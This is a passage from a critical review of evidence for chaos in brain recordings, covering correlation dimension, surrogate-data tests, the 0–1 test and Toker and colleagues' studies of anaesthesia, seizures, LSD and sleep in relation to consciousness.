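Samples taken close together in time can distort this method's result. A smooth signal hardly changes from one sample to the next, so neighbouring samples form close pairs whether or not the system ever returns to an earlier state. These pairs lower the slope because a short piece of path is close to a line. In 1986 the physicist James Theiler suggested leaving pairs recorded within a certain time of each other out of the sum, an exclusion now called a Theiler window.

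The amount of data also limits the dimension that anyone can measure. N points make about N²/2 pairs. To measure the slope over even a tenfold range of ε, there must be some pairs left at the smaller distance, where the count is 10^D times lower. Less than one pair is left once D exceeds roughly

D_max ≈ 2 log₁₀ N

With 10,000 samples, or 40 seconds of EEG at 250 samples per second, the highest dimension that can be estimated is about 8. Estimating a dimension of 12 would take a million samples, or 67 minutes, during which the person's state would probably change. In *Indications of nonlinear deterministic and finite-dimensional structures in time series*, Andrzejak, Lehnertz and colleagues (2001) applied this rule, which they took from the physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle. Their recordings had 4,096 samples each, so they rejected any estimate above 7.2. The rule is lenient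 for an EEG because successive samples are very similar, so 10,000 of them contain much less information than 10,000 independent samples.

Chaos with many variables may therefore be impossible to identify by its dimension. Rajan considers this kind of chaos more plausible for neural activity than anything like the Lorenz attractor.

### Lyapunov exponents from a recording

λ is closer to the definition of chaos, and the basic way to estimate it from data is simple. For each point in the reconstructed space, find the nearest other point, leaving out those recorded at nearly the same time. Follow both points forwards and record the distance between them. If the system is chaotic, the average logarithm of this distance rises along a straight line with slope λ, and then levels off when the distance approaches the width of the attractor.

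Noise shortens the straight part. If the noise in a recording of the Lorenz system is 1% of the attractor's width, smaller differences can't be detected, and a 1% difference grows to the full width in only about 5.1 time units (ln 100 / 0.9056).

Noise can also make the distance between points appear to grow when the underlying signal has no such growth. Two points may look like nearest neighbours partly because noise has pushed them together. At the next sample the noise is different, so they jump apart. *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* points out that a periodic signal can give a positive exponent this way. Over longer times, noise can instead lower the estimate, as it may have done in the study of jhāna. A noisy recording can therefore give a λ that is too high or too low, depending on which part of the curve the researcher fits.

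### Early reports of chaos in the EEG

In 1985, Agnessa Babloyantz and colleagues estimated correlation dimensions for human EEG and reported low-dimensional chaos in deep sleep. *Low-dimensional chaos in an instance of epilepsy* (Babloyantz and Destexhe, 1986) gave a dimension of 4.05 ± 0.05 for deep sleep and 2.05 ± 0.09 for an epileptic seizure, and took the low value for the seizure as evidence of a chaotic attractor. Other groups also found low dimensions, and Alain Destexhe found one in the last stage of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder that produces regular waves in the EEG. In waking and REM sleep, the slope used to estimate the dimension did not level off as the embedding dimension m increased.

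These figures are well within the data limit, since even 1,000 samples would allow a dimension of up to 6. But random signals can give similar figures. White noise, in which each value is independent of the last, fills a space of any number of dimensions. An EEG is much smoother than white noise, because brain tissue, the skull and the recording equipment all weaken fast activity. Work in 1989 showed that noise with a power-law spectrum, strong at low frequencies and weak at high ones, can have a finite correlation dimension. Rapp and colleagues later reported that filtered noise can mimic a low-dimensional chaotic attractor. A slope that levels off is therefore not enough to show that a signal is deterministic.

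Paul Rapp had himself reported chaotic neurons in monkeys in 1985. In *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, Theiler and Rapp (1996) reanalysed single-channel EEG from healthy people, for which an earlier analysis had suggested a low dimension. They used a version of the Grassberger–Procaccia method that is less sensitive to the similarity of neighbouring samples, and found that the low-dimensional structure was an artefact of that similarity. They concluded that linearly filtered noise may describe the recordings better. The correlation dimension was also of little use for distinguishing EEG at rest from EEG during mental activity. They left open whether other measures, or several channels analysed together, might reveal structure they had missed.

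### Surrogate data

Theiler and Rapp also compared the recordings with surrogate data, which is artificial noise that rises and falls at the same rates as the recording. *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* explains that if a method finds low-dimensional chaos in both, its result for the recording is not evidence of chaos.

The usual way to make a surrogate is to split the recording into sine waves, keep the strength of each wave, choose its starting point at random, and add the waves up again. The surrogate has the same spectrum as the recording, but the randomization removes any deterministic rule that tied one moment to the next, apart from the simple correlations that the spectrum describes. A refined version also gives the surrogate exactly the same set of values as the recording.

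Researchers then compute a statistic, such as the correlation dimension, for the recording and for, say, 39 surrogates. If the recording is just noise of this kind, it has a 1 in 40 chance of having the lowest of the 40 values. A value lower than those of all the surrogates is therefore significant at the 2.5% level.

Such a result rules out a specific hypothesis, stated in *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity*, that the data come from a linear, random, Gaussian process whose statistics do not change over time, possibly seen through a distorting but invertible measurement. A recording can fail to fit this description because it is chaotic, but also because it comes from a noisy limit cycle or because the person became drowsy halfway through. Andrzejak and colleagues warn of another problem, that the surrogates may not match the recording's spectrum closely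 enough. It is good practice to check the surrogates first, as the title of *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity* advises.

When researchers compared EEG recordings with surrogates, they often found nonlinearity without low-dimensional chaos. *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables* analysed 16 channels recorded from a relaxed 20-year-old with closed eyes. Her EEG differed significantly from the surrogates but showed no sign of a low dimension. Palus (1996) also detected a nonlinear component inconsistent with low-dimensional chaos, and suggested a mixture of randomness and deterministic oscillations that change over time.

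The study by Andrzejak and colleagues allows the best comparison between conditions because it used the same settings for all of them. It covered 500 segments of 23.6 seconds, 100 for each row of the table below, from five healthy volunteers and five patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside the skull before surgery. Besides the correlation dimension, the team measured how well the signal's recent past predicts its future. For each point in the reconstructed space, they found five similar moments, earlier or later, averaged what happened next, and compared the average with what the signal did. In a deterministic system, similar states have similar futures, so the prediction error should be smaller than for surrogates.

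| Recording | Segments with a smaller prediction error than all 39 surrogates | Segments with a usable dimension estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, eyes open | 4 | 0 |
| Healthy, eyes closed | 9 | 0 |
| Patients between seizures, healthy side | 14 | 7 |
| Patients between seizures, epileptic side | 37 | 27 |
| During seizures | 89 | 76 |

About 2.5 of every 100 segments would fall in the first column by chance. The EEG of people with open eyes is therefore consistent with filtered noise, but the seizure recordings clearly are not. The comparison between healthy people and patients is harder to interpret because the healthy people's recordings came from electrodes on the scalp and the patients' came from electrodes inside the brain. Scalp electrodes pick up signals from far more neurons, through tissue that blurs them.

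Andrzejak and colleagues say that their results give "no indication of chaos", even for seizures. They say they expected this because in a purely chaotic brain every tiny input would change behaviour dramatically. I find that reason unconvincing. A chaotic network can respond reliably to a strong input that temporarily suppresses its chaos, and small differences in the activity of single neurons might grow without changing what a person does.

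### Noise and order at different scales

By 2009, the waking EEG looked like noise, even though the brain that produces it is highly structured. El Boustani and Destexhe tried to reconcile these facts by comparing human EEG, recordings from cat cortex, and a model.

The human recordings showed much the same pattern as in the 1980s. The correlation dimension was lowest during seizures and in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, somewhat higher in deep sleep, and too high to measure in REM sleep and when people were awake with their eyes open. Estimates of λ were positive in every state, but this alone is little evidence of chaos, because noise can also produce positive estimates.

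In the cats, eight pairs of electrodes in the parietal cortex recorded the local field potential and the firing of nearby neurons. While the animals were awake, the intervals between firings looked just like those of a Poisson process, in which each event is independent of the last, as in radioactive decay. Bursts of firing across the electrodes were also the sizes expected from independent random firing. In deep sleep, firing was similar, except that all the recorded cells paused together, in time with the slow waves in the field potential.

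The model had 5,000 simplified neurons, four-fifths of them excitatory, with random connections between 2% of pairs. Its equations contained no randomness. With weak inhibition, the neurons fired in a regular, synchronised rhythm, and the network's average activity had a low correlation dimension. As inhibition increased, the rhythm broke up into irregular firing, and the dimension rose until it no longer levelled off. In that state, the neurons also fired like a Poisson process. **A deterministic network can therefore look like noise in standard tests.** A waking EEG that is indistinguishable from its surrogates could be either chaos or noise.

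El Boustani and Destexhe then used two measures that depend on scale. The finite-size Lyapunov exponent is the growth rate of a difference of a chosen size between two states, roughly ln 2 divided by the time the difference takes to double. The ε-entropy is the rate at which one needs new information to track the state with precision ε. For noise, the ε-entropy keeps rising as the precision gets finer, whereas for a low-dimensional deterministic system it stays level over a range of scales.

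The finite-size exponent had no clear plateau in most states, so it was not much help. The ε-entropy had a plateau at large scales in seizures, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, two stages of non-REM sleep and the alpha rhythm, but not in REM sleep or in waking with open eyes. At small scales every state looked like noise. Likewise, the model had a plateau when its neurons fired in synchrony but not when they fired irregularly. El Boustani and Destexhe compare this with a fluid, whose molecules move almost at random while the flow as a whole can be orderly.

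This is a plausible account of how an orderly EEG can arise from disorderly neurons, but it is weaker evidence that the EEG is chaotic. A plateau suggests that a few variables dominate at that scale, which would also be true of a noisy limit cycle. El Boustani and Destexhe also report no comparison between the human recordings and surrogates. Andrzejak and colleagues made that comparison and could not obtain a usable dimension from any of their 100 segments with closed eyes, when the alpha rhythm is strong.

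### The 0–1 test

The mathematicians Georg Gottwald and Ian Melbourne developed a test that avoids delay embedding. It can be pictured as a walker who turns through the same angle c before every step, and whose jth step has length φ(j), the jth value of the signal. A negative value means a step backwards. If every step had the same length, the walker would circle within a small area. A periodic signal also normally keeps the walker within bounds. A chaotic signal changes the lengths so irregularly that the walker drifts away like a particle in Brownian motion, and the average squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time.

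The algorithm turns this into a number:

1. Choose an angle c at random. Gottwald and Melbourne use values between π/5 and 4π/5.
2. Compute the walker's position after each step n:

   p(n) = Σ φ(j) cos(jc) and q(n) = Σ φ(j) sin(jc), summed from j = 1 to n

3. For each n up to a tenth of the length of the recording, compute M(n), the average squared distance between positions that are n steps apart.
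4. Calculate the correlation between M(n) and n. It is near 1 if M(n) grows steadily and near 0 if it stays bounded.
5. Repeat with about 100 values of c. The median of the 100 correlations is the K statistic.

The test uses the median because some angles give misleading results. If the signal contains a rhythm that matches the walker's turning, the steps add up in one direction and the walker keeps moving away, even though the signal is periodic. In *On the Validity of the 0-1 Test for Chaos* (2009), Gottwald and Melbourne proved that with unlimited data the test gives 0 for periodic and quasi-periodic motion, such as the tides, and 1 for sufficiently chaotic motion.

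With limited data, K can be too high or too low. Sampling a smooth signal too often makes K too low. For the Lorenz system, 100,000 samples taken 0.005 time units apart gave K near 0, whereas 5,000 samples taken 0.05 apart gave K near 1. Weak chaos is also easy to miss. When Gottwald and Melbourne set the parameter of the logistic map only 0.001 beyond the edge of chaos, 2,000 samples gave K = 0.027. With weak chaos, K rises as the recording gets longer, which distinguishes it from periodic motion, but this helps only if a longer recording is available. Gottwald and Melbourne can make the test less sensitive to measurement noise, but doing so also makes it less sensitive to weak chaos. They consider this trade-off unavoidable in any test for chaos.

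The most serious weakness of the 0–1 test is that random noise can also give K near 1, because random step lengths make the walker's path a random walk. The test distinguishes chaotic from regular motion in a system already known to be deterministic, so a test for determinism has to come first.

Toker and colleagues built this into an automatic procedure. It first computes the recording's permutation entropy, which measures how varied the rank orders are in short runs of samples (for three samples, "lowest, highest, middle" is one order). If the value lies within the range for surrogates, the procedure classifies the signal as random and stops. Otherwise it removes measurement noise, thins out the samples if they are too close together, and applies a modified 0–1 test.

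They tested the procedure on many simulated systems, with 100 recordings per system and 10,000 samples per recording, and added measurement noise of up to 40% of the signal's standard deviation. The table shows how many of the 100 recordings the procedure classified correctly in five cases.

| Simulated system | True type | No added noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the cortex, waking | Chaotic | 100 | 100 | 83 |
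| Model of the cortex, seizure | Periodic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lorenz system | Chaotic | 100 | 97 | 36 |
| Random walk within bounds | Random | 100 | 59 | 100 |
| Sine map with rare random kicks | Random | 55 | 22 | 78 |

Results for most of the other systems were more like those in the first two rows. The procedure also correctly classified every real signal whose type other researchers had already established, including a chaotic laser and the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease. When Toker and colleagues applied it to heart rate, which many earlier studies had called chaotic, it classified 13 of 15 recordings as random and two as periodic.

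The procedure often classified the sine map in the last row of the table as chaotic, although it is not. The map follows a simple rule but receives a random kick on about 1% of steps. The procedure might also misclassify brain activity that is basically orderly but receives occasional random inputs.

The procedure can also miss chaos that is present, because it treats "random" and "chaotic" as mutually exclusive. The best version of the claim about consciousness describes "a metastable chaotic state of a driven, noisy system". When Toker and colleagues added noise to the rules of chaotic systems rather than to the measurements, the procedure classified more of the signals as random as the noise grew stronger. If a brain were both chaotic and noisy enough, the procedure would classify its signal as random at the first step and never test it for chaos.

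K also doesn't measure how chaotic a signal is, since strong and moderate chaos both give values near 1. Toker and colleagues use the permutation entropy of the cleaned signal for that. In the cortical model, the rank correlation between this entropy and λ was 0.69 without measurement noise but only 0.24 with 40% noise, so small differences in entropy between noisy recordings may be weak evidence of differences in λ.

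### Whether seizures are chaotic

In its review, AI Impacts considers it disputed whether the normal EEG is chaotic, and says that any chaos in it must have many dimensions. This agrees with the surrogate tests. But AI Impacts calls the EEG during a seizure "clearly chaotic", with an attractor simple enough to reconstruct by delay embedding. Its source is the 1986 paper by Babloyantz and Destexhe, whose title refers to a single instance of epilepsy.

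The measured dimension of 2.05 ± 0.09 is compatible with both chaotic and non-chaotic motion. The correlation dimension of the Lorenz attractor, which is chaotic, is about 2.05. But the range also includes 2, the dimension of quasi-periodic motion with two rhythms. An ordinary limit cycle has a dimension of 1, but noise or slow drift in its amplitude can raise the estimate. Noise can also make λ seem positive for either of these non-chaotic motions.

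Surrogate tests show that seizures are more than filtered noise. In rats with experimentally induced seizures, Pijn found that the correlation dimension dropped sharply when a seizure began and differed conspicuously from the values for surrogates. The 89 out of 100 segments in the study by Andrzejak and colleagues support the same conclusion. This result was almost guaranteed, because many seizures consist of a large wave that repeats almost identically several times a second, and scrambling the starting points of its component sine waves destroys its shape. A noisy limit cycle would therefore pass this test as easily as a chaotic attractor.

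A fairer test would preserve the repeating wave and destroy only the structure that chaos would add. In *On the Evidence for Low-Dimensional Chaos in an Epileptic Electroencephalogram*, Theiler cut a recording of a seizure into its individual cycles, each a spike followed by a slow wave, and shuffled them. If the seizure is chaotic, the small irregularities of one cycle should help to determine those of the next. Shuffling would destroy this link, but should make no difference if the irregularities are just noise. *Surrogate Test to Distinguish between Chaotic and Pseudoperiodic Time Series* describes another kind of surrogate for nearly periodic signals and applies it to a recording of a human heartbeat. The heartbeat's correlation dimension was within the range for the surrogates, so the test found no evidence of chaos.

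Seizures vary a good deal, and some may well be chaotic. Araújo, Reyes-Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Chaotic and stochastic dynamics of epileptiform-like activities in sclerotic hippocampus*, looked for both kinds of dynamics in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. But for seizures in general, the surrogate tests support only "strongly nonlinear and nearly periodic", not "clearly chaotic". Seizures that abolish awareness are therefore a less secure counterexample to the claim that chaos is sufficient for consciousness than the AI Impacts review suggests.

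Other papers make similar claims about the EEG as a whole. *Selection of Embedding Dimension and Delay Time in Phase Space Reconstruction* states that many studies have found the EEG to come from chaotic systems, and then analyses the University of Bonn recordings, which Andrzejak and colleagues made public after finding no indication of chaos in them.

### What an analysis should report

A reader can judge a claim of chaos in a brain recording only if the researchers report enough to exclude the errors above:

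1. **The recording and its filters.** This includes the number of samples, the sampling rate, the filters and any stretches left out. A narrow filter turns noise into something close to a sine wave, so it can create apparent order. Toker (2021), in *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, published code that selects the cut-off frequency by a fixed rule, which at least stops researchers from choosing whichever filter gives the result they want.

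2. **The settings, and what happens when they change.** If λ is positive with a delay of 20 milliseconds and negative with 30, the sign of λ reveals nothing about the brain. For the K statistic, the most important checks are the sampling interval and the length of the recording.

3. **The surrogates.** The report should state how the researchers made them, how many there were, how closely their spectra match the recording, and what hypothesis they test. For a seizure or a strong alpha rhythm, at least one set should preserve the rhythm.

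4. **How many segments failed the test for determinism.** Suppose 80% of segments pass under anaesthesia but only 30% in waking. Comparing K between the segments that pass would then compare most of the anaesthetised recording with an unusual part of the waking one.

5. **Results for simulated signals of known type.** Researchers should run the whole procedure on a chaotic model, a noisy limit cycle and filtered noise, each with the same length, filters and noise level as the recordings. If the procedure cannot tell these apart, it cannot classify the brain either.

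6. **A model in which λ can be calculated directly.** Toker and colleagues recommend using their procedure together with a model where possible. Researchers can restart a model from slightly different states, which avoids the main difficulty with recordings.

Models fitted to recordings are becoming more common. One such method, DeLASE, estimates how stable brain activity is under anaesthesia and is described in a later section. *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism* learned a set of equations from recordings of absence seizures (brief lapses of awareness) and found that the equations have a chaotic attractor. The model reproduced the recordings well. The six main patterns of activity accounted for 90.1% of the variation in the recordings and 91.3% in the model.

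That is better evidence for chaos in a seizure than a correlation dimension from one electrode, but a good fit to the waveforms does not guarantee the right λ. The logistic map is periodic at r = 3.83 and chaotic at r = 3.82, so a small error in a fitted parameter can change whether the model is chaotic. Researchers who take λ from a fitted model should therefore fit many versions, for example to different parts of the recording, and report how many are chaotic.

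## Chaos in waking, anaesthesia, seizures and psychedelic states

The most direct test so far of whether consciousness depends on chaos is a 2022 study by Toker and colleagues. They applied the K statistic to recordings from people and monkeys who were awake, anaesthetised, having seizures or on LSD. Most earlier research on criticality and consciousness looked for power laws, in which events become rarer in a regular way as their size increases. Power laws occur at many kinds of critical point, so finding one does not show what lies on either side of the critical point. Toker's team tested one particular boundary, the edge of chaos.

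### The Steyn-Ross model

Nobody can calculate the Lyapunov exponent λ of a brain directly, so the team started from a mean-field model of the cortex developed by Moira Steyn-Ross, Alistair Steyn-Ross and Jamie Sleigh. The model tracks the average activity of the excitatory and inhibitory cells in each patch of cortex instead of individual neurons. The patches influence one another through ordinary synapses and through gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between inhibitory cells.

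Two instabilities compete in this model. A Turing instability breaks the activity up into spatial patterns, with some patches more active than others. A Hopf instability makes the activity rise and fall rhythmically. The balance between them determines the state of the simulated cortex:

- In waking, excitation balances inhibition and the gap junctions are strong. The two instabilities interact, and the result is weak chaos.
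- A drug such as propofol prolongs inhibition and slightly weakens the gap junctions. Large, slow waves appear, and they are strongly chaotic.
- If the gap junctions become very weak, the Hopf instability wins. The whole cortex then oscillates periodically, as in a generalised seizure.

The prediction about anaesthesia is surprising because slow waves look more orderly than the waking EEG. It came well before Toker's study. *Chaotic dynamics underpins the slow oscillation of general anesthesia and nonREM sleep* (Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and Sleigh, 2012) described the slow waves of anaesthesia as chaotic in both space and time.

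Toker's team simulated each of the three states for ten seconds, along with 773 other settings of the model. To find λ, they switched off the model's noise and measured how quickly two almost identical simulations diverged. They then switched the noise back on and used Lempel–Ziv complexity to measure how much information the activity contained.

Lempel–Ziv complexity measures how hard a signal is to compress. Researchers first turn the signal into a string of zeros and ones, based on whether its amplitude is above or below average. In one common version, an algorithm then reads the string from left to right and makes a cut whenever the current piece has not occurred before. The string 0101010101010101 gives three pieces (0, 1, and a remainder that repeats what came earlier), whereas 0001101001000101 gives six. Slow signals are easier to compress than fast ones, so the team divided each result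 by the complexity of surrogate data with the same spectrum.

In the model, complexity was highest when λ was close to zero and fell on both sides. Waking was near this peak, slightly on the chaotic side. Complexity was lower in anaesthesia, which was further into the chaotic side, and in seizures, which were on the periodic side.

This led to the prediction that LSD's effect on K should show which side of the peak the waking brain is on. Psychedelics are known to increase the Lempel–Ziv complexity of brain activity. To become more complex, a brain slightly on the chaotic side of the peak has to become less chaotic, while one on the periodic side has to become more chaotic.

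### The 2022 recordings

The team had ECoG recordings from two macaques and five epilepsy patients while they were awake. It also had recordings from the two macaques and three of the patients under propofol, in some cases combined with the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane, and two patients had generalised seizures. MEG recordings came from a third patient with a seizure and from 16 volunteers who took LSD on one occasion and a placebo on another.

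For each channel, the team used an algorithm to look for a slow rhythm between 1 and 6 Hz and filtered out everything faster. The cut-off averaged 3.3 Hz. They then reduced the signal to its successive peaks and troughs and applied the 0–1 test. In long recordings, K is close to 1 for both moderate and strong chaos, but in short ones it rises more gradually with the strength of the chaos, so it can serve as a rough measure of it. When the team processed the simulations in the same way, K correlated at 0.84 with the model's true λ, so it accounted for about 70% of the variation.

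The results matched all three predictions. Under anaesthesia K rose and complexity fell, and during seizures both fell. LSD lowered K slightly and raised complexity. The volunteers whose K fell most tended to rate their LSD experience as more intense (ρ = 0.55, p = 0.033).

To check for the upside-down U, the team fitted one straight line to the low values of K and another to the high values. The shape counts as real only if the first line slopes significantly up and the second significantly down. The median Lempel–Ziv complexity over single channels passed this test, as did the complexity of all channels strung together. A third version, which measures the channels jointly, failed because its upward slope was not significant (p = 0.137). The article's text describes these outcomes the wrong way round, but its table of results is clear.

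The study also addresses two objections that discredited earlier claims of chaos in the brain. Most of the slow signals passed a test for determinism, and the amount of randomness did not differ between states. Differences in the cut-off frequency or in the strength of slow activity did not explain the differences in K.

### Weaknesses of the 2022 study

The samples are very small, apart from the LSD group. All the data on the left-hand side of the U, where activity is too regular, come from three people having seizures, and the data on the right-hand side come from two monkeys and three patients.

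The recordings are also short for this purpose. A signal with no frequencies above 3.3 Hz has at most about 65 peaks and troughs in ten seconds, whereas Gottwald and Melbourne used thousands of values in their examples. The correlation of 0.84 shows that the method can work with so few values, but only for signals like the model's.

The team measured the two axes of the U over different frequency ranges, chaos below about 3 Hz and complexity up to 45 Hz. LSD might therefore make slow activity less chaotic and fast activity more complex through separate mechanisms, in which case the brain would not be moving along a single curve.

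The evidence about which side of the edge the waking brain occupies is weaker still. Toker's team call the LSD result their main evidence for the chaotic side, but they warn that it needs replication because K depends on how the data are prepared and varies more near the edge. With fixed cut-off frequencies, the overall trend was similar but the results for individual states were less consistent. Some periodic settings of the model were also as complex as the chaotic ones, so high complexity does not show which side the brain is on.

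### An index of consciousness

Toker's team also turned K into a score, c, for how close a recording is to the edge of chaos:

c = K/α if K is below α

c = 1 − (K − α)/(1 − α) if K is α or above

The score is 1 when K equals α and falls to 0 as K approaches 0 or 1. The theory does not specify α, so the team tried 19 values from 0.05 to 0.95 on 12 subjects: the five from the anaesthesia recordings, the three with seizures, and four patients recovering from traumatic brain injuries. After correction for the number of values tried, scores for conscious and unconscious states differed significantly only at α = 0.85 (p = 0.016). At this α, a K of 0.95 scores 0.33 and a K of 0.75 scores 0.88, so extra chaos lowers the score much faster than extra regularity.

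The correction makes the p value fair, but the team chose α using the same subjects they tested it on, so the score might do worse on new patients.

In all four patients with brain injuries, c rose as they recovered. K was higher during unconsciousness in three of them, as under propofol, and lower in the fourth, as in a seizure. The model predicted the direction of this change for anaesthesia and seizures but not for brain injury, so a change either way could count as a success, which makes the result less impressive. The team also judged consciousness by whether patients could answer questions or move purposefully, which would miss someone who was aware but unresponsive. Some patients had received painkillers or anaesthetics on the same day, and the team could not establish exactly when.

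### The 2024 study of the thalamus

The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex and between cortical regions. In *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, Toker, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on recordings from the thalamus and cortex together, this time using all activity from 1 to 13 Hz. The table compares the results of the two studies.

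| State | Prediction | Toker, 2022 | Toker and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | More chaotic than waking | K higher in two macaques and three patients | K higher in nine rats (p = 0.002); not significant in ten people (p = 0.065) |
| Generalised seizure | Periodic | K lower in three patients | K lower in seven rats with inherited epilepsy (p = 0.0078) |
| Psychedelic | Slightly less chaotic than waking | K slightly lower in 16 people on LSD | K lower in five mice on 5-MeO-DMT (p = 0.0312) |

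The animal results are stronger than they look from the p values, because every rat and every mouse changed in the predicted direction. The p value for nine animals, 1/512 or about 0.002, is the lowest this test can give with that many, and it occurs only if all nine change as predicted. The other two p values are also the lowest possible for seven and five animals.

The human result matters most for a theory of human consciousness, but it missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 even in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.13. The article nevertheless reports that propofol destabilised the activity in humans. The ten people had essential tremor and were having electrodes implanted to treat it, and the analysis used only one minute of waking and one minute of anaesthesia from each. The effect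 may be real but too small to detect in so little data.

Toker and colleagues also measured communication between the cortex and the thalamus. In conscious states, slow activity in one structure carried information that appeared in fast activity (52 to 104 Hz) in the other. Propofol and seizures reduced this transfer in both directions. The psychedelic increased it from cortex to thalamus but not from thalamus to cortex.

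The 2024 article includes a new model in which the transfer of information peaks near λ = 0. This result is not independent support for the theory, because the team used machine learning to choose values for the model's 185 adjustable parameters that made simulated waking weakly chaotic, simulated anaesthesia strongly chaotic and simulated seizures periodic. They also required the waking version to show the transfer of information. A model built this way could hardly have contradicted the theory. The Steyn-Ross model is better evidence because its published account of anaesthesia predates this comparison.

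### What follows if the unconscious cortex is more chaotic

If these results are right, a conscious cortex is less chaotic than an anaesthetised one. The cortex can then be strongly chaotic without any experience, so chaos is not sufficient for consciousness. A monitor that checked only for chaos would classify patients under propofol as awake. Chaos might still be necessary, since both chaos and consciousness disappeared during seizures.

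A narrower claim remains tenable, which is that the slow activity of a conscious cortex is weakly chaotic and close to the edge of chaos. This claim needs both a lower and an upper limit on λ, and nobody has yet established the upper one. Even the lower limit, λ = 0, is hard to identify in a recording, because no fixed value of K corresponds to it in every system.

It is also unclear whether distance from the edge of chaos helps explain the loss of consciousness. The waking state in the Steyn-Ross model is close to four transitions: the Turing and Hopf instabilities, the onset of chaos, and a switch from high to low firing rates. Anaesthesia crosses only the last. In the model, consciousness therefore disappears when the neurons start firing much less, and the stronger chaos could be a side effect.

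Neither study included people dreaming under anaesthetic doses of ketamine. If closeness to the edge of chaos supports experience, their K should stay near its waking value. A rise in K like the one seen under propofol would count against the narrower claim too.

### Deep sleep at the edge of chaos

The group that developed the model instead places the edge of chaos in sleep. In *The sleeping brain regulates to the edge of chaos*, Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and Sleigh (2014) adapted the model to natural sleep, in which the inhibitory transmitter GABA increases and acetylcholine decreases. The simulated cortex was chaotic in all stages of non-REM sleep, but as sleep deepened, the balance shifted towards the Hopf instability, which at its extreme produces a seizure.

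Most people do not have seizures when they fall asleep, so Steyn-Ross and colleagues proposed that a protective mechanism keeps the sleeping cortex near the edge of chaos without letting it cross. In their simulations, gap junctions adjusted according to how closely inhibitory cells' firing matched across the cortex. This adjustment moved the slow waves from chaos to the very beginning of order, and when it failed, a seizure usually followed.

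On this account, the brain is closest to the edge of chaos in the deepest sleep, when people are least likely to be conscious. If so, closeness to the edge could not by itself make a brain conscious, although it might still be one of several conditions. The proposal comes from a short conference abstract based on simulations. Toker's team had real recordings, but none from sleep. Measuring K in ECoG recordings of a whole night could test the two accounts against each other. If Steyn-Ross and colleagues are right, K should be clearly lower in deep sleep than under propofol, although both states produce large slow waves.

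Sleep recordings mostly support the idea that unconsciousness moves the brain away from criticality, but they concern other kinds of critical point. Gervais, Boucher and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states*, found 49 studies of criticality in altered states, 13 of them on sleep. The most common method was to measure neuronal avalanches, which are bursts of activity that spread from cell to cell. Most of the sleep studies found that non-REM sleep departs from criticality. But researchers who recorded from electrodes inside the brains of five epilepsy patients concluded that deep sleep is the state closest to criticality. In another study, eight healthy adults stayed awake for 40 hours, and their brains moved steadily further from criticality until they slept. They were conscious throughout those 40 hours, which is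 hard to reconcile with any theory that equates consciousness with being near a critical point.

The results for anaesthesia are mixed as well. Nearly all the studies of people found a departure from criticality. But in 12 rats under desflurane, avalanche sizes matched those expected at a critical point, and stopped matching as the rats woke up.

A seizure can be both "supercritical", as Gervais and colleagues call it in their review, and on the periodic side of the edge of chaos, as in Toker's account. These descriptions also seem to clash, but they refer to different properties. A seizure is supercritical as an avalanche because each burst of activity triggers a larger one until the whole cortex is involved, and it is periodic because the resulting waves repeat.

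### Psychedelics and the entropic brain

The neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris, one of Toker's co-authors in 2022, introduced a broader theory about psychedelics and complexity with colleagues in 2014, called the entropic brain hypothesis. Entropy here means how unpredictable the brain's spontaneous activity is, and it is usually measured by Lempel–Ziv complexity. *The entropic brain today* (Carhart-Harris, 2026) proposes that, within some range, experience seems more expansive as this activity becomes more unpredictable, while very low entropy goes with unconsciousness.

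A good deal of evidence supports the correlation. In 2017, Michael Schartner and colleagues found that LSD, psilocybin and low doses of ketamine all increased the Lempel–Ziv complexity of MEG recordings, and other groups have since repeated this with EEG. In cats and rodents, a low dose of ketamine raises complexity and an anaesthetic dose lowers it. General arousal does not seem to explain the effect, because the stimulant methamphetamine did not significantly increase complexity in a study where low doses of LSD did.

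One exception, cited by Carhart-Harris, is a 2022 study by Aamodt and colleagues in which complexity varied with the stage of sleep but did not seem to track dreaming. If that is right, complexity may follow the general condition of the brain more closely than experience.

Entropy is also different from chaos. White noise has the highest Lempel–Ziv complexity of any signal, but it is not chaotic. A rise in complexity under LSD is therefore compatible with more chaos, less chaos or more noise, and the entropic brain hypothesis could be correct even if the brain were never chaotic.

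Psychedelics bring the brain closer to criticality in both theories, but they seem to do so from opposite directions. In the 2014 version of the entropic brain hypothesis, the normal waking brain is just short of criticality, and psychedelics move it away from order. Toker's team place it just beyond the edge of chaos, with LSD making it more stable. Carhart-Harris cites this 2022 result as support for the original prediction. It does support the claim that psychedelics bring the brain closer to criticality, but the directions are compatible only if the theories refer to different critical points. The online argument about jhāna also depended on which critical point was meant.

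Researchers also disagree about whether psychedelics take the brain past the critical point. Two fMRI studies that Gervais and colleagues reviewed found that LSD moved the brain towards criticality, and one of them found some evidence of the same for psilocybin. Another study in their review, of 15 people, found that a psychedelic dose of ketamine moved the brain away from criticality. According to Carhart-Harris, work by Ruffini and colleagues on LSD (2023) and by Irrmischer and colleagues on DMT (2025) suggests that these drugs push the brain beyond the critical zone. Activity there is more random and has less of the structure that makes criticality useful.

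As of June 2026, Carhart-Harris takes neither side. Psychedelics seem to strengthen some signs of criticality and weaken others, so the answer may depend on which sign researchers measure, as well as on the drug and the dose. This is a reasonable reading of conflicting results, but it leaves the theory without a firm prediction about criticality to test.

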